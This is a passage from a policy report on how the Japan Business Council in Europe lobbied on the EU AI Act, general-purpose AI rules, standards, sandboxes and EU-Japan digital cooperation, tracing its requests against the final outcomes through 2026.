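| Confirm that the declaration of conformity can be digital | Article 10 allows manufacturers to provide it online |

JBCE won some room for self-assessment but lost on AI that performs safety functions, which mattered most for the overlap with the AI Act.

In 2020, JBCE wanted sectors with strict safety rules to stay under existing law, with amendments if necessary. A year later, in its machinery paper, it opposed amendments that would have put AI requirements into one of those laws. JBCE aimed to avoid duplicate regulation both times, but the two positions do not fit together easily because they assigned AI to different laws.

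The two can be partly reconciled if machinery law covers general safety and only the AI Act sets AI-specific rules. A robot manufacturer would then still have to comply with both laws, the burden JBCE had warned about in 2020. The German engineering association VDMA complained of this kind of double regulation during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, according to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. The 2026 amendments, which leave those duties to machinery law, are closer to what JBCE asked for in 2020 than to its 2021 paper.

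### AI liability

JBCE (2022) announced on 10 January that it had answered a Commission consultation on adapting liability rules to AI. The notice contains no arguments, so it does not show whether JBCE supported new rules.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims who could not see how an AI system worked. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI output that led to the harm. JEITA (2022) welcomed the proposal but noted that it did not define the damage it covered.

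In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU did revise its product liability law, which now expressly covers software, including AI. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. National law still governs most other claims over AI.

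### JBCE's requests during the negotiations

On 22 June 2022, JBCE's Digital Innovation Committee met Dragoș Tudorache at the European Parliament to discuss EU-Japan digital cooperation. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Tudorache and Brando Benifei wrote the Parliament's report on the AI Act. JBCE's *Round Table Discussion with MEP Tudorache* (2022) reports that the participants discussed the draft report and that JBCE intended to send Tudorache its comments. The meeting shows that JBCE had access to one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, but it does not show what changes JBCE asked him to make.

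The annual report for 2023 gives more detail on what JBCE wanted. It feared that excessively strict requirements would hold back innovation and deter foreign companies from the EU market, and it made several specific requests:

- **Biometric identification:** JBCE opposed extending the ban to uses with little or no risk, or to uses where public safety outweighed the risk. The Parliament wanted to ban all real-time remote identification in public places. The final Act bans only police use and allows exceptions.
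- **High-risk systems:** JBCE considered the duties too heavy for systems classified by "intended use", and wanted a clearer definition. Article 6(3) now exempts some systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk. Software that removes duplicate job applications may qualify, but software that profiles applicants cannot.
- **Transparency:** the proposal required providers to tell people that they were dealing with AI unless this was obvious from the context. JBCE wanted more clarity. Article 50 now refers to what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, which still leaves room for judgement.
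- **Sandboxes:** these are schemes in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. JBCE did not want member states to restrict them to national companies, and proposed international sandboxes with Japan and other countries. The Act requires every member state to provide access to a sandbox, but does not create a joint scheme with Japan.

### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

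The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly according to their intended purpose. This was hard to apply to foundation models, since the same model might power a translation tool and software for screening job applicants. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed direct duties for the developers of such models, including assessing and reducing risks.

France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November. Agence Europe reported that they wanted a code of conduct, initially without sanctions, because they believed the risks lay in the applications. Regulating only the applications poses a problem because a company building a product on another firm's model may not know how that firm trained or tested it.

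In February 2023, before the Parliament had settled its position, the signatories of EuroCommerce's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) asked it to take more time, restrict Annex III to truly high-risk uses and avoid overlaps with existing law. The signatories included the car makers' association ACEA and MedTech Europe, which represents medical technology companies. In September, around fifteen associations asked the negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

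Two more statements followed in late November. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), which had 33 signatories, called for limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. It also warned that a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single AI product. That figure is of little use for estimating costs to the large multinationals that JBCE represents. Four days later, in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), six technology associations opposed new copyright duties and the classification of models as "highly capable" by criteria with no clear link to risk.

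JBCE did not sign the February statement or either of the November ones. Its only known public comment on the subject from this period is a short entry in its annual report. There, JBCE said it had closely monitored the discussions on generative AI and that the law should provide legal clarity while keeping such systems "operationalisable for companies". It did not say whether it preferred the Parliament's rules or a code of conduct.

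Some JBCE members may also have been represented by DIGITALEUROPE, but associations signed its November statement, so the signatures do not show which companies it represented. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), published in October, DIGITALEUROPE asked for light rules on general-purpose AI that focused on sharing information between companies. Like JBCE, it supported the OECD definition of AI. It also wanted the Act to be enforced through existing product-safety bodies and companies to have 48 months to prepare.

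The negotiators kept binding rules for model developers in the agreement of 8 December 2023, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act gave most high-risk systems 24 months to comply and AI in products 36 months, though the 2026 amendments extended both periods. JBCE welcomed the agreement despite "some concerns", which it did not specify, and asked the Commission and the member states for guidelines to help companies comply.

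## General-purpose AI, standards and EU-Japan cooperation since 2024

On 5 March 2025, seven months after the AI Act entered into force, JBCE presented its wishes on AI at a roundtable in Brussels. The roundtable was part of the EU-Japan Digital Partnership, through which the Commission and Japanese ministries have cooperated since 2022 on subjects such as semiconductors, data and AI. JBCE made four proposals:

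- international coordination on general-purpose AI
- harmonised standards
- a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute
- yearly joint "sandbox" exercises, in which companies would try out AI systems under the supervision of regulators.

None of these requires an amendment to the AI Act, and JBCE had made most of them before. According to EU-Japan Digital Partnerships' *Report on the Public-Private Stakeholders Workshop* (2024), Lars Brückner called on 17 April 2024 for joint sandboxes and closer links between the two AI bodies. He suggested that the sandboxes focus on generative AI and examine whether the two sides' rules, standards and systems are compatible. JBCE offered to help find participants.

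### How a joint sandbox could work

In a sandbox under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company and the national authority agree on a plan for the trial. The company then develops and tests its system under supervision, sometimes in real conditions, and the authority can stop the trial if serious risks remain. The authority cannot fine a company under the Act if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company is still liable for any damage it causes. At the end, the authority writes an exit report that the company can use in its conformity assessment.

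The Act has no procedure for running a sandbox jointly with a government outside the EU, but authorities in the EU and Japan could supervise parallel trials. For example, a manufacturer could test software that summarises blood results at one hospital in Germany and another in Japan. The German authority would apply the AI Act, and a Japanese ministry would use Japan's sandbox scheme, which dates from 2018. The two authorities could agree in advance to measure how often the software leaves out an abnormal result, then compare their findings while each hospital keeps its own patient data.

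A joint exercise would not make a Japanese approval valid in the EU. A manufacturer could add the Japanese results to its technical documentation, but it would still need an EU conformity assessment. Japanese bodies could carry out that assessment only if the EU and Japan had an agreement of the kind Article 39 allows.

At the 2024 workshop, the Commission's AI adviser, Juha Heikkilä, said that cooperation could lead to such mutual recognition in the longer term. He invited Japanese companies to join the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme to help companies prepare for the Act. The workshop's explicit request for a mutual recognition agreement on AI came from ADRA, a European association for AI, data and robotics, not from JBCE.

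Digital Partnerships in Action (2025), the EU-funded project that helped to organise the 2025 roundtable, reported "strong support" there for joint initiatives such as AI sandboxes, but did not say who supported them. Its main recommendations mention joint pilots and demonstrators instead of sandboxes.

JBCE's emphasis had changed by October 2025. In seminar slides that month, Canton proposed a pilot project on AI in public procurement and advanced manufacturing but did not mention a sandbox. In April 2026 the EU-Japan Business Round Table (2026) recommended joint pilots using sandboxes in high-risk areas such as health and public services. The ministers' statement of May 2026 supports joint pilot projects in general but does not include an AI sandbox. Neither the EU nor Japan has publicly adopted JBCE's yearly exercise.

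One practical obstacle is that the Commission represents the EU in the Digital Partnership, while national authorities run most sandboxes. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 provides for an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office for certain systems built on general-purpose models. This would give Japan a single counterpart for the kind of AI that JBCE had in mind.

### General-purpose AI and the Code of Practice

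When JBCE called for coordination on general-purpose AI, the EU was still working out how its new rules would apply. The duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025. Shortly beforehand, the Commission issued guidelines explaining which companies and models the rules cover (DLA Piper, *Innovation Law Insights*, 2025).

Article 53 requires providers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft or tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

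The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific commitments. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for describing a model. Another chapter covers copyright, and a third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies.

Few Japanese companies train general-purpose AI models. NEC is one, with a family of language models called cotomi. A Japanese company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally appoint a representative there and meet the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act.

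Copyright may be the hardest part of compliance for a Japanese developer of general-purpose AI. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows developers to use protected works for data analysis, including AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In the EU, owners can reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, a provider's copyright policy should respect these reservations even if the training took place outside the EU. A developer could therefore train a model lawfully in Japan and still have difficulty offering it in the EU.

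Many more JBCE members build products on other companies' models. Adding a chatbot to a product does not by itself make them model providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fujitsu, for example, developed its Takane model from one by the Canadian company Cohere, so whether it counts as a provider would depend partly on how much further training it did.

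These companies can still be providers of the finished AI system, subject to all the high-risk duties that apply. To meet them, they need to know what the underlying model can do and where it fails. Article 53 entitles them to this information, which partly addresses the problem behind the 2023 dispute over foundation models. The code's standard form makes suppliers easier to compare, but the manufacturer must still test the model in its own product.

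No JBCE submission on the code is publicly known, nor any role for JBCE in drafting it.

International coordination could reduce the paperwork for companies that do develop models. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD now runs a reporting framework based on it. Participants at the March 2025 roundtable saw convergence between this process and the AI Act. The two cover many of the same risks, but only the Act is binding, so a company cannot use a Hiroshima report as proof that it complies with EU law.

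### The AI Office, the AI Safety Institute and Japan's AI law

JBCE wanted to bring together the EU's AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which have different powers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The institute, founded in February 2024, publishes guidance on testing AI but cannot fine companies.

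They could still agree on test methods. If both used the same test for dangerous instructions, for example, a developer could run it once in Japanese and several European languages and give the results to both. The AI Office would decide for itself whether the results satisfied EU law.

The difference between the two bodies reflects the difference between the two laws. Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote the development and use of AI. The law created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to adopt a basic plan. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate and issue guidance when AI has harmed people's rights. The law has no list of high-risk systems, no conformity assessment before sale and no fines. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and medical devices, still apply.

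A Japanese exporter can therefore comply fully with Japan's AI law and still have almost none of the documents that the EU requires for a high-risk system. Full alignment would require Japan to adopt much stricter rules or the EU to give up many of its own. JBCE's more limited proposals for common tests and standards are easier to achieve because they leave both laws in place.

### Why late standards matter to exporters

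When JBCE called for harmonised standards, the lack of them had already begun to delay the Act. In May 2023 the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

Without the standards, a manufacturer must choose its own level of accuracy, and an outside assessor may reject that choice after the design is finished. The risk is greater for an exporter with engineers in Japan and a product that takes years to develop, since a late change may also require new tests for other markets.

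Industry groups made the same complaint in Brussels. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (February 2026) attributed the timing problem to missing standards and guidance. The group wanted legislators to solve that problem first and then examine whether the Act worked in practice.

International standards could not fill the gap on their own. The European committee can adopt standards from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI where they fit the Act, but those standards were not written for it. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI and leaves it considerable freedom to set its own objectives, while the Act requires the provider of each high-risk system to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of its procedures, but the certificate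 does not create a presumption that its product complies with the Act.

This limits what JBCE could gain from its long-standing preference for ISO and IEC standards, although common terms and test methods would still save work. In 2024 JBCE also asked for Japanese organisations to have easier access to Europe's standards bodies, and for joint meetings to update companies on progress. CEN and CENELEC replied in the workshop's feedback survey that they already held annual meetings with the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee (JISC) and offered places for technical observers.

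JBCE has worked with INSTAR, an EU-funded project on international digital standards, but that work concerned cybersecurity and does not show that JBCE contributed to the AI Act's standards.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus gave companies and standards bodies more time. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they were late. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but they will get no automatic extension if the standards are late again.

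| Date | What applies under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
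| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products |

The narrower meaning of "safety component" and the transfer of machinery to Section B of Annex I are the changes that matter most to JBCE's manufacturers. The amendments also extend some concessions for small businesses to slightly larger companies, which does little for JBCE's multinational members. They give the AI Office a larger role in supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and give member states more time to set up their sandboxes. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

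In its annual report for 2025, JBCE welcomed the reform's simplification but warned against inconsistency with earlier rules. The concern is reasonable, because a robot manufacturer that had prepared to apply the AI Act directly must now wait for the Commission to write the corresponding requirements under machinery law. The manufacturer has more time, but some of its preparation may be wasted.

JBCE did not join the main industry appeal near the end of the negotiations, though this does not mean that it disagreed with the appeal. On 10 April 2026, fifteen technology associations called for a rapid agreement "focused on simplification", according to Agence Europe's *Europe’s digital industry still hopes to influence negotiations*. They supported several changes that Parliament and Council had already adopted, particularly the new timetable.

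Other Japanese associations do sign such statements. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE, 2026) joined 21 other associations on 26 May in criticising the direction of the Council's negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the wider package of changes to EU digital law.

### The Business Round Table's recommendations

JBCE has a formal role in the EU-Japan Business Round Table, which sent its latest recommendations to both governments on 16 April 2026. Mikihito Saito, then JBCE's president, co-chaired the working party on trade and regulation (EU-Japan Business Round Table, 2026). The working party on digital innovation, led by Hidenori Furuta of Fujitsu and Philippe Godbout of the French software company Dassault Systèmes, wrote the recommendations on AI. These are joint positions of European and Japanese business, so they cannot be read as JBCE's own.

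The Round Table asked for closer cooperation on AI standards between the EU and JISC, and with ISO and IEC. It wanted regulators to assess risk by use case and to respect existing legal concepts in each industry. It also thought it "premature to expect convergence" on the risks of AI, so common risk categories seem unlikely soon, although participants at the March 2025 roundtable had encouraged harmonising them.

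The EU-Japan Business Round Table opposed placing risk management and legal liability only on developers, arguing that AI is "neutral" and its effects depend on how it is used. The AI Act already gives deployers duties, so it does not quite do what the Round Table opposed. Even if AI is neutral, that does not settle who should bear most of the burden. For example, an employer chooses how to use recruitment software, but only its developer may be able to find out that it scores older applicants unfairly.

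### What the two governments agreed

The EU and Japan have repeatedly promised to involve business in their cooperation. At their summit in July 2025 they launched a Competitiveness Alliance covering trade, supply chains and regulation. The EU's diplomatic service said in a factsheet that this work would proceed "in close cooperation with the private sector" (EEAS, 2025). The summit's joint statement names JBCE, which confirms that it is among the business groups the governments recognise, but the statement does not commit them to its positions.

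Ministers then met in Brussels on 5 May 2026. The table compares JBCE's requests from 2024 and 2025 with the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026).

| JBCE's request | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|
| Closer links between the AI Office and the AI Safety Institute | A Cooperation Arrangement on AI research, innovation and safety |
| Regulatory alignment on generative AI | More cooperation to improve "mutual understanding" of each side's rules |
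| Joint AI sandboxes | No sandbox; general support for joint pilot projects |
| Common standards and better access to European standards bodies | Support for making JISC a "Companion Standardisation Body" of CENELEC; no specific commitment on AI standards |
| Mutual recognition in cybersecurity | Further work on possible mutual recognition for connected devices |
| Japan's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | An agreement in principle, which the ministers welcomed |

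JBCE got closest to what it wanted on research and on links between institutions. The ministers promised much less on regulation, since mutual understanding does not require either side to change its rules or accept the other's checks. Mutual recognition has advanced further for connected devices than for AI, where Japan has no equivalent assessment for the EU to recognise.

The match between JBCE's requests and later results does not show that JBCE caused those results. Negotiations on Horizon Europe were already under way when JBCE first urged progress in April 2024. In October 2025, Canton referred to a possible "administrative arrangement" with the AI Safety Institute. He put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that he was supporting an idea officials had already raised.

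The evidence for an earlier contribution is better. Mitsuru Ikeda of Japan's Digital Agency said that a March 2022 recommendation by DIGITALEUROPE, JBCE and JEITA had "served as a catalyst" for the Digital Partnership, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU-Japan Digital Partnership Seminar* (2025). Ikeda dated the first proposal for the partnership to September 2021, so the associations helped to advance an existing plan.

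### "Made with Common Values"

European governments increasingly want to favour goods made in Europe when they buy equipment or award subsidies. JBCE has answered the slogan "Made in Europe" with "Made with Common Values", which implies that the EU should treat companies from like-minded countries such as Japan as partners, wherever they manufacture. In 2026, the Business Round Table similarly asked both sides to introduce new technology through cooperation between trusted partners rather than through a "Made in Europe" approach.

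The AI Act applies the same product requirements to European and Japanese providers. But a Japanese company could meet all of them and still lose a public contract because of a preference for European suppliers. Such a preference could also undermine the pilot project that Canton proposed, since public procurement was one of its two subjects. A rule based on "common values" would be harder to apply than one based on origin, because a purchasing authority can more easily check a factory's location than judge whether a supplier's country shares the EU's values.
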